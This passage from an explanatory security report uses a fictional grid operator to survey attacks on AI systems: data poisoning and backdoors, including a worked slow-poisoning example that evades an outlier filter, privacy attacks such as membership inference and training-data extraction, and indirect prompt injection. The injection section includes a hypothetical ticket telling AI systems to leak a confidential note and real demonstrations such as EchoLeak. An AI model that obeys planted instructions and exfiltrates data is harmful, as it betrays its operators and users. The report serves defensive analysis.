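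However, 0.1 percent of the text was about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 percent of requests, compared with 20 percent with the same trigger and about 500,000 documents. The 1.4 percent comes from a single training run and may be partly noise. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times as many as in the 2025 study and had a much weaker effect, so 250 documents is not a general threshold.

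Fine-tuning studies also differ on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor that switched off a model's refusals, and poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) was enough for a success rate above 90 percent. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 training runs aimed at making an agent call a tool without the user knowing. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up about half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

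In *SilentCall*, as in the 2025 study, the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a poison that gives a model a hidden preference, such as one for a certain country. In its tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same 40% share.

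A possible explanation is that a backdoor with a distinct trigger gives the model a separate rule to learn, and clean examples without the trigger do little to contradict that rule. A general preference affects many kinds of answers, so clean examples counteract it, much as accurate readings reduce the effect of false ones on the average in the one-number forecast.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical account of the first case, using a model with a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the model uses fixed features and to π^(−1/4) if it learns its own, where π is the poisoned fraction of the data. When that fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must become 100 times stronger in a fixed-feature model but only ten times stronger in one that learns its features. This makes the near-constant count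 of poisoned records less surprising, although by the same formula a fixed number of them would still need a slightly stronger trigger as the dataset grew. The result for a single neuron also may not hold for a language model, which is far more complex.

For Eastmarch, these results apply mainly to the assistant, whose underlying model the vendor bought or built from web text. None of the percentages carries over to the forecasting model, which is small, outputs a number and trains on data from a limited set of meters. Few outsiders can write to that data, but someone who gets into the data store could alter a large share of it.

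### Slow poisoning and drift

The forecasting model is also exposed because Eastmarch retrains it every month. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI security research often assumes defenders can test a model offline under controlled conditions, while infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running, which limits when they can test, among other difficulties. Operators therefore need a way to tell whether a system is under attack while it is running.

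As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners say that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from ordinary drift, and an abrupt change from an attack, because attackers often want a quick and large effect.

An attacker who is willing to wait can defeat this rule. Suppose true demand at 6 p.m. is always 1,000 megawatts, and Eastmarch retrains a simple averaging model each month on that month's readings alone. As a precaution, it discards any reading more than 5 percent away from the current forecast. An intruder in the data store can alter 60 percent of the readings, and sets each of them 4 percent below the current forecast F, so they all pass the filter. The next forecast is

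F(new) = 0.6 × 0.96 × F + 0.4 × 1,000

| Month of retraining | Forecast (megawatts) | Are honest readings still in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 976 | Yes |
| 2 | 962 | Yes |
| 3 | 954 | Yes |
| 4 | 950 | Yes |
| 5 | 912 | No |
| 6 | 875 | No |
| 12 | 685 | No |

*All figures are illustrative.*

For four months, the accurate readings slow the forecast's fall. By the fifth month, they are more than 5 percent above the forecast, so the filter discards them as outliers and the model trains only on false readings. From then on, the forecast falls by 4 percent a month. Security researchers call this gradual approach boiling-frog poisoning. The forecast never changes dramatically in a single month, and if Eastmarch measures accuracy only on readings that pass the filter, the error it measures never exceeds 5 percent.

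The attack in this example is hard to carry out. If the intruder controlled half the readings instead of 60 percent, the forecast would settle at about 962 megawatts and the filter would keep the genuine readings. A factory that tampers with its own meter could do far less. Real forecasting models also use weather and several years of history, which would slow the decline. Actual demand would still be 1,000 megawatts, so operators would have to find the missing generation every evening and would eventually look for the cause. The attack works only while nobody compares the forecast with an independent measurement, such as the output of the power stations.

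An intrusion detector that flags unusual network traffic has the same weakness if it retrains on recent traffic. An intruder can send slightly unusual traffic, wait until the detector has learned to treat it as normal, and then send traffic that is a little more unusual. The intruder doesn't need access to a data store, because the detector retrains on any traffic it doesn't flag.

The rule also fails for backdoors. The agents Hu and colleagues trained never issued the malicious command on one set of ordinary tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06 percent of samples on another. Someone monitoring their everyday performance would have seen neither a gradual nor an abrupt change.

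Abrupt changes also often have innocent causes. NSA's examples of drift include a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would change the data overnight. The closure of a large factory would do the same at Eastmarch.

Mistaking slow poisoning for drift can make matters worse, because the sheet's remedies for drift include retraining on the latest data, and each retraining adds more of the attacker's records. The speed of a change is a reasonable clue about where to look first, but it can't replace a check on the data. Eastmarch could keep an old copy of the model and a set of readings that engineers have verified by hand, and test each new model against both before using it.

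### What hashes, signatures and ledgers can detect

NSA recommends protecting the data itself with hashes, digital signatures and a provenance ledger. A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. A provenance ledger is a signed record of where each piece of data came from and every change made to it. People can add entries to the ledger but cannot delete them. NSA also recommends that organisations check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

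Suppose Eastmarch buys meters that sign every reading. At 6 p.m. a factory is drawing 40 megawatts.

| What happens | Figure in the training file | Does the signature check pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 40 | Yes |
| An intruder edits the copy on the office server | 32 | No |
| Somebody tampers with the sensor, and the meter signs what it receives | 32 | Yes |
| A technician sets the wrong scale, and the meter signs the result | 4 | Yes |

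The signature protects the reading from the moment the meter signs it. It would stop the intruder in the slow-poisoning example, who edits stored data, but it can't detect a figure that was already false, because the meter has correctly signed the value it received. The ledger would have the same limitation. It would accurately show that the 32 came from this meter at 6 p.m. and that nobody had altered it since. NSA similarly notes that content credentials, signed labels that record the origin of a picture or document, do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

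Eastmarch needs a second measurement to catch the tampered sensor. The substation that feeds the factory has its own meter, and if that meter shows 40 megawatts leaving while the factory reports 32, an engineer should investigate. Once the tampering is discovered, the data team can use the ledger to find every reading from the tampered sensor and retrain without them.

Checking hashes can also reject good data. Carlini and colleagues compared an image collection from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes their hashes. A user who insisted on a match would have lost 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass that check.

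For a web page that nobody has vetted, there is no trusted original to hash in the first place.

### Filtering, dilution and ensembles

When the data may be false from the start, the defender can try to filter out suspicious records before training. *GradSentry* (2026) does this by analysing the gradient that each training example produces. In tests on the language model Llama-2-7B, it found every poisoned example in every setting, and the backdoors stopped working in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

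Draganov and colleagues tested 11 other defences, and none reliably stopped their attack. They instructed one model to favour a certain subject and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to praise it, and trained other models on the rest. Many of those models still developed the preference, even when the researchers told a separate model exactly how the attack worked and used it to filter the data, or used another model to paraphrase every answer.

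These results don't contradict each other, because the published tests of *GradSentry* used known backdoor attacks and Draganov and colleagues did not try it against theirs. Their attack also has limits. Unless they state otherwise, every example in their training data was poisoned, and the success rate ranged from 6 to 96 percent across the combinations in one set of tests. Still, a filter's perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop a new one. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the finished model as well, though audits in their own tests found the problem only some of the time.

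Another defence is dilution, which means adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. NSA suggests it when those examples are few. It works for the one-number forecast, and probably against poisons whose effect depends on their share of the data. But it may achieve very little against backdoors like the one Souly and colleagues tested. Five months after NSA's sheet came out, they reported that a hundredfold increase in clean examples had barely affected their backdoor.

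NSA also recommends ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Eastmarch could divide its meters into nine groups, train one model on each group to predict total demand, and use the median of the nine forecasts. An attacker who corrupted the meters in one group could spoil only one model, and would need to corrupt five groups to control the median. Each model would have less data and would probably be less accurate. All nine would also use the same commercial weather service, so false weather data could distort all nine forecasts.

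## Recovering sensitive data from models, gradients and embeddings

Even if Eastmarch restricted access to the Alder note in its document store, a model trained on the note could still leak its contents. Researchers have developed several kinds of attack that recover information about training records or stored documents without opening the original files.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker does | What the attacker obtains |
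|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A candidate record and query access | Compares the model's behaviour on the record with that of models that never trained on it | A verdict on whether the record was in the training data |
| Training-data extraction | Query access, and often some of the surrounding text | Prompts the model to complete the text | Passages or values from the training data |
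| Model inversion | Query access or weights, and often some facts about the target | Searches for the input that best explains an output | A hidden attribute, or a typical example of a category |
| Gradient reconstruction | The model, and the updates an organisation sends during shared training | Solves for records that would produce those updates | The records, exactly or approximately |
| Embedding inversion | Stolen embeddings and use of the model that made them | Searches for text with the same embedding | The text, exactly or approximately |

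### Why a model retains traces of its records

Even the one-number forecasting model holds information about individual readings. Suppose it averages 60 evening readings to forecast 1,000 megawatts, and the forecast rises to 1,001 when Eastmarch adds one more evening. Anyone who sees both forecasts can work out the new reading: 61 × 1,001 − 60 × 1,000 = 1,061 megawatts.

A neural network has many weights that can store traces of individual training records. Training favors any change to these weights that lowers the error on those records. The model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general knowledge of English. But nothing else in the data helps it predict a relay's serial number or an engineer's mobile number, so it can lower its error on these only by storing something specific to that record.

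*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often confuse. A model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the sequence in its output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. In tests on books, the researchers found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages to which it gave a probability of 10⁻²¹ or less. At a billion attempts a second, producing such a passage would take more than 30,000 years on average.

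### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2017). Carlini, Chien and colleagues recast it as a statistical test, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022).

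The attacker trains many reference models that resemble the target, some on data that includes the candidate record x and some on data that doesn't. For each one the attacker notes the loss ℓ, which is the model's error on x. These losses form two distributions. The attacker then measures the target model's own loss on x and computes

Λ = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)

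If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that x was in the training data.

Suppose the losses form a bell curve around 2.0 for reference models that trained on the record and around 3.0 for those that did not, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target's loss is 1.8, Λ is about 16. An attacker who claims membership whenever the loss is below 1.84 will wrongly flag 1 percent of the records that were not in the training data (the false-positive rate) and correctly flag 37 percent of those that were (the true-positive rate).

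Even at those rates, most of the records the attack flags can be false alarms. If the attacker tests 10,000 records and only 100 were in the training data, the rule finds 37 of them and wrongly flags 99 others. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness partly for this reason, and that ordinary measures against overfitting removed much of the attack's advantage without reducing the model's accuracy. LiRA also requires many reference models and detailed knowledge of how the developers trained the target model, according to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026).

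### Does it work on large language models?

Several groups reported that membership inference works well on large pre-trained language models, with an AUC of around 0.8. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. But these groups took their outside records from texts written after the model's training ended, so an attack could score well by distinguishing newer text from older. When Duan, Suri and colleagues removed such differences in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the attacks barely beat guessing. Those attacks used little compute and no reference models, so a better attack might have succeeded.

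*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training over 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each, and running LiRA. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over a large text collection. More passes made the attack stronger, raising the AUC for one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

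Pre-trained models therefore do contain a signal, but it is weak. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and the study found no steady relationship between size and vulnerability when the training data grew with the model. An outsider also could not afford to train 128 reference copies of a frontier model, as the study did for each of its small models.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts that LiRA identified were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data. But an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of those. A successful membership test is therefore poor evidence that an attacker can obtain the text.

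### Why a small internal corpus is riskier

Fine-tuning a model on company documents makes it easier for an attacker to recover them. The corpus is small and engineers usually train on it several times, so each document has a larger influence on the weights. If the base model is public, an attacker can also compare it with the fine-tuned model instead of training reference models.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original model. For each token of a candidate text, the attack measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. It uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, because training on a text has a clearer effect there. The score is the sum of the increases divided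 by the sum of the decreases, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data. The attack runs each model once per text.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 news passages and measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

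| Model | Weights | Found after full fine-tuning | Found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA helps a great deal, but the values in the last column rise with model size, and companies now often fine-tune larger models than these. The comparison also covers only one LoRA setting.

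An attacker could use the test to check guesses about Eastmarch. Suppose they write 200 sentences, each naming a different transformer as the sole supply to Alder, and one matches the planner's note. At the rates for a fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the test would almost certainly flag the true sentence and about two false ones. In practice it would do worse, because the sentences differ by only one word and training on one raises the probability of the others. The attack also needs the probability of each token, which an assistant that returns only text doesn't provide.

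### Training-data extraction

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from GPT-2, some containing personal details.

Such results are easy to overstate because a good language model can produce a common phrase without having memorised it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum for a valid claim as 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words, and criticises a recent paper that counted five-word matches. Cooper and colleagues tested the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia by giving it the start of each passage. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data and 1.84 percent of comparable passages that were not in the training data, so about 24 percent of the apparent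 extractions were good predictions rather than memorised text.

A minimum of 50 tokens doesn't suit infrastructure secrets, since passwords, phone numbers and relay settings are much shorter. For these, the evidence of memorisation depends on how easily someone could guess the value. A model that outputs a random 16-character password has almost certainly memorised it, but it might output "port 80" without having memorised it, because that is the standard port for web traffic. The best check is again to test the model on similar values that it never trained on.

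*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) includes such a check. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on e-mails from the energy trader Enron. Their most effective prompting method recovered 6.33 percent of the e-mail addresses in the training data, compared with 0.11 percent of addresses from messages the model had not seen. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.56 and 0.05 percent. The model was an unusual type that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, and prompts that gave only the preceding text recovered less than 2 percent of either kind of data.

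Fine-tuned language models can also leak network data. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of cyber threat reports, then prompted it with text from those reports with the sensitive details removed. The model produced 12 to 14 percent of the IP addresses and 18 to 19 percent of the port numbers. These figures need some discounting because the team trained for 14 passes, which is a lot, and counted every exact match as a leak, even a lucky guess of port 80. The IP address result is more convincing because IP addresses are harder to guess.

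Language models are much more likely to reproduce sensitive values that are repeated in their fine-tuning data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, each between one and 50 times. They then gave each fine-tuned model the text that came before each value and checked whether the value appeared in the output. Two of the four models reproduced at least half of the values that occurred ten times. A third reached that level only at 50 repetitions. The fourth, VaultGemma, never reached it, and was also the only one whose developers had used a privacy-protecting method in its original training.

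Noor and colleagues used LoRA with the same two main settings as Ilić and colleagues. LoRA evidently doesn't protect a value that recurs often, such as the control room's direct number in the signature of every ticket. Their test was demanding, though, because they also trained the models to output personal details as part of a legitimate task. By contrast, the models in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) did not memorise details in document headers until the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. These details were among the most frequent in the data, but the headers were irrelevant to the task. The number of times a value is repeated is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will leak.

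Commercial models usually have safeguards against reproducing training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They also tested other books, and in most of their experiments they recovered 10 percent or less. The results show that an operator cannot rely on a vendor's output safeguards alone. The percentages do not estimate Eastmarch's risk, because a famous novel is widely copied and quoted online and a planner's note is not.

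### Model inversion

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to an input. Suppose Eastmarch published a forecast from the formula

demand = 900 + 8 × (degrees below 15 °C) + 60 × (1 if the steelworks' furnace is running, otherwise 0)

If the temperature is 5 °C and the forecast is 1,040 megawatts, the furnace must be running, because the forecast would otherwise be 980 megawatts. A competitor of the steelworks could track its production this way. With a more complex model, the attacker tries possible values of the hidden input and chooses among them based on how well each explains the output and how common it is.

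In the founding experiment, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using some basic facts about each patient (*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, 2014). Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart then reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, 2015).

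The face attack worked because each category in that model was one person. When a category covers many records, inversion tends to give a blurred average of them. If a model sorts transformers into "healthy" and "failing", an attacker could learn what a typical failing transformer looks like. That is much less useful than knowing which transformer is failing.

### Reconstruction from gradients

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the gradients or weight changes to a coordinator, who combines them into a new shared model. Grid companies might do this to build a better fault detector without showing each other their readings.

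Gradients can reveal those readings, however. Take a linear model with the estimate f = w·x + b and the squared error (y − f)² on one record. The gradients are

for w: −2(y − f) × x

for b: −2(y − f)

The coordinator can divide the gradient for the weights by the gradient for b to get x. Suppose a company's record is a load of 40 megawatts at 3 °C, and the estimate is 10 too low. The company sends gradients of (−800, −60) for the two weights and −20 for b. Dividing gives (40, 3), the exact record. The coordinator also knows the model, so it can compute f and add 10 to find y.

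Such a simple division doesn't generally work for deep networks. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started from random dummy data, computed its gradient, and adjusted the data until its gradient matched the observed one. They recovered images almost pixel for pixel, and some text.

Averaging makes the readings harder to recover. If the company sends one gradient averaged over 1,000 readings, the division above yields only a weighted average of them, which many different sets of readings would fit. Companies can also use secure aggregation, in which each adds a random mask to its update and the masks cancel in the sum, so the coordinator sees only the total. NSA recommends secure multi-party computation, the broader family of such techniques, alongside federated learning, but warns that the computation required may limit its use. Neither averaging nor secure aggregation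 protects the finished model, which can still leak data through its answers.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings can reveal sensitive data, though developers sometimes treat them as anonymous because people can't read them. An attacker can compare embeddings the same way a retrieval system does. Someone who has stolen the embedding of the Alder note, and can run the model that produced it, could embed a few hundred guesses about Alder and see which comes closest to the stolen embedding.

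In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from a stolen embedding. The model guesses the text, embeds its guess, compares the two embeddings and revises the guess over several rounds. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts (about 24 words) exactly, as well as patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Passages in a search index are usually longer and harder to recover word for word, but an attacker may need only one detail, such as the name of an electrical transformer.

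This attack hardly matters for Eastmarch's index, which stores the passages next to their embeddings, so a thief could read the text directly. It is dangerous when a company keeps its text in-house but sends the embeddings to an outside search service, believing they are harmless. Embeddings need the same protection as the documents they come from.

### What infrastructure data would give an adversary

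Most of the measurements above come from news, novels, e-mail and encyclopaedia articles, and the risk to grid topology is inferred from them by analogy. It seems reasonable to expect that a model fine-tuned on Eastmarch's tickets would leak equipment names and phone numbers roughly as the Enron model leaked addresses, but none of these experiments tested that. Topology may be harder to extract than a phone number because it is scattered over many documents, or easier because the same facts recur in many of them.

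The privacy harm from raw household electricity readings is well established. Greveler, Justus and Löhr found in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (2012) that readings taken every two seconds could reveal which film a television was showing. Half-hourly readings are far too coarse for that, and a forecasting model that sums the readings of thousands of households retains much less about any one of them. A model trained for a single factory or a small feeder would reveal more.

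The most direct evidence comes from health data, specifically the genetic markers and the names in clinical notes. Health data also shows that learning only that someone's record was in the training data can do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on HIV patients, that fact reveals the person's diagnosis. Similarly, if a utility trains a model only on customers it suspects of stealing electricity, it would reveal that the customer is a suspect. An attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing that a particular substation was in Eastmarch's training data, because the data includes every substation.

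### Differential privacy

The defences so far depend on guesses about what an attacker will try. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

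The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D contain the record x, and let D′ be the same data without it. Let S be the set of all trained models for which the attacker would conclude that x was in the training data. Then P[M(D) ∈ S] is the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), and P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If δ = 0 and the false-positive rate is 1 percent, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7 percent of the training records when ε = 1, because e^ε is about 2.72. When ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same calculation gives a limit of 2,981 percent, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the opposite verdict, "x was not in the training data", lowers the limit to 99.97 percent, which is still almost no guarantee.

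The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every record, shrinks ("clips") any that is longer than a fixed length, sums them and adds random noise. Clipping limits the influence of any one record, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

Noor and colleagues tested DP-SGD with ε = 5 and extracted none of their planted values from any of the four models, even at 50 repetitions. Clipping without noise only delayed the leaks. The formal guarantee cannot explain why DP-SGD prevented extraction. At ε = 5, it allows an attack with a false-positive rate of 1 percent to reach a true-positive rate above 99 percent. It also applies to one record at a time, so for a value that appears in 50 records, ε grows to 250. DP-SGD seems to protect data much better in practice than the guarantee implies, but the evidence comes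 from particular attacks, and differential privacy was meant to replace reliance on such tests.

Operators also have to decide what counts as one record. A household with a half-hourly meter produces 17,520 readings a year, so a privacy guarantee for each individual reading does little to hide whether the household was in the data.

These protections reduce accuracy. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, an easy task. Accuracy fell from 98.3 percent without differential privacy to 97 percent at ε = 8, 95 percent at ε = 2 and 90 percent at ε = 0.5. Noor and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy varied between their language models. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues simulated treatment with differentially private dosing models, and found that privacy settings strong enough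 to stop their attack would expose patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

Adding noise to protect privacy reduces accuracy most for small datasets, and small internal corpora are also the easiest to attack. Suppose Eastmarch publishes the average load of n households, each between 0 and 10 kilowatts. One household can change the average by at most 10/n kilowatts, and a standard method with ε = 1 adds noise of about that size. For 10,000 households the noise is about 1 watt, which is negligible. For 100 households it is about 100 watts, perhaps a tenth of the true average.

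### Deduplication, masking, output limits and unlearning

Removing duplicate documents before training should help, because repetition makes extraction easier. But it works best on exact copies, and the control room's number may appear in 50 different tickets. Batan Arachchige and colleagues found that port numbers and software versions recurred in so many reports that removing the repeats would have made the data less useful.

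Masking replaces sensitive values with realistic substitutes, and NSA recommends it where possible. Automatic tools find names and e-mail addresses fairly well, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider them poorly suited to the formats in threat reports. They might also fail to flag a sentence such as "T2 is the only supply to Alder" as sensitive. Attackers may be able to recover even masked values. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reconstructed redacted details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

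An operator can also limit what the model reveals. Withholding token probabilities blocks the attack by Ilić and colleagues in its published form, and capping queries slows repeated attempts. Filters can check answers for sensitive material. *CTIGuardian* uses a second language model to refuse suspicious questions and redact answers, and its developers report that it balances privacy and usefulness better than a conventional redaction tool. None of these measures helps once someone has copied the weights. The assistant can also reveal documents it retrieves, regardless of what the model has memorised.

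Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model without retraining from scratch, typically through further training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. It requires access to the weights, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues warn that it may also remove useful knowledge. The record may also remain in the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine step to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent. If Eastmarch ever asks its vendor to unlearn the Alder note, it should test the compressed version that its engineers will use.

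## Hostile instructions and false documents in deployed assistants

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data or copy its weights can still write text for the deployed assistant to read. Anyone who files a ticket at Eastmarch, or sends it an advisory, can get text into the assistant's prompt. That text might contain false information or instructions that the assistant follows.

### Why language models follow instructions in documents

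Prompt injection is the use of text in a model's prompt to make the model act against the wishes of its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in content that the assistant reads while working for someone else, so the attacker doesn't need an account.

A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of text. Special markers separate the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages, but the model calculates the next token from all of them with the same weights. So a sentence in a retrieved ticket can affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the user. Databases avoid a similar problem by accepting commands and values separately, but a language model takes everything through a single input.

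Developers train models to rank the parts of the prompt. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes an instruction hierarchy in which a model should put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved document. Training makes the model tend to follow this ranking, but no code enforces it. An attacker can also imitate a higher-ranking part of the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a fake search result copied the style of the model's own reasoning. The model continued as though it had written that reasoning itself, and ran a command that sent simulated user data to the attacker.

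Eastmarch could not solve the problem by deleting every instruction from its documents, because transformer manuals are full of instructions that engineers need the assistant to repeat, such as "isolate the unit before opening the cabinet". The model has to determine from the meaning and context of the same text whether a sentence is advice for an engineer or a command for the assistant.

### From a contractor's ticket to a stolen note

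Suppose Eastmarch now filters search results by each user's permissions, so a contractor who asks about Alder no longer sees the planner's note about transformer T2. A dishonest contractor files a ticket about a noisy cooling fan at Alder. Further down in the ticket, the contractor adds a paragraph, worded like a company rule, instructing AI systems to include the site's supply arrangements in any inspection order. The ticket goes into the assistant's search index with the others.

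Nothing happens until a control-room engineer asks the assistant to arrange an inspection of the fan. The search finds the ticket and the planner's note, which the engineer is allowed to read, and both go into the prompt. The assistant opens the work order and copies the note into its description. Orders for routine inspections go to a crew without a supervisor's approval, and Eastmarch has hired the contractor's firm for such jobs. The contractor reads the note in the work order, while the engineer sees only a message confirming the inspection.

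The theft requires an assistant that has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can write, and can send data where the outsider can see it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Eastmarch could keep contractors' tickets out of any prompt that contains topology notes. It could also replace the free-text description in inspection orders with an asset number and a task from a fixed list. Cutting off private data altogether would make the assistant useless, since its job is to answer questions about that data.

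An injection can do other damage without meeting all three conditions. A ticket that made the assistant open 50 needless inspections would tie up crews for days, even if the assistant had no access to private data.

The ticket also stays in the index, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that malicious content there can affect later questions and sessions. Help Net Security describes a demonstration, called Morris II, of how such content can spread. A malicious e-mail entered an assistant's retrieval store, and the assistant then wrote e-mails that contained the same instructions along with sensitive information.

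### Flaws in commercial assistants

Security researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft in products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security found in January 2025. A single e-mail from outside the organization could make Copilot leak confidential details from an employee's messages and files. The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

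When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail and followed the instructions in it, putting confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displayed the answer then tried to load the image, which sent the address and the details in it to the attacker.

Aim Security's demonstration got past three Microsoft defenses: a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a rule that blocked images from unapproved sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The paper's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but it was a researchers' demonstration on a real product.

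Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* covers two flaws in ChatGPT, The Hacker News covers one that involves Google Calendar, and Help Net Security describes GeminiJack. These were also all demonstrations by researchers.

| Flaw and product | Found by | Date | Data exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security | January 2025 | The user's e-mails and files | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
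| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research agent | Radware | 2025 | Gmail inbox | OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT linked to other services | Radware | September 2025 | Data in services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub | OpenAI fixed it in mid-December 2025 |
| GeminiJack, Google's Gemini Enterprise | Security researchers | 2025 | Company data within reach of the search tool | Google separated its Vertex AI Search product from Gemini Enterprise |
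| Calendar flaw, Google Gemini | Miggo Security | Disclosed January 2026 | Details of private meetings | Fixed before the disclosure |

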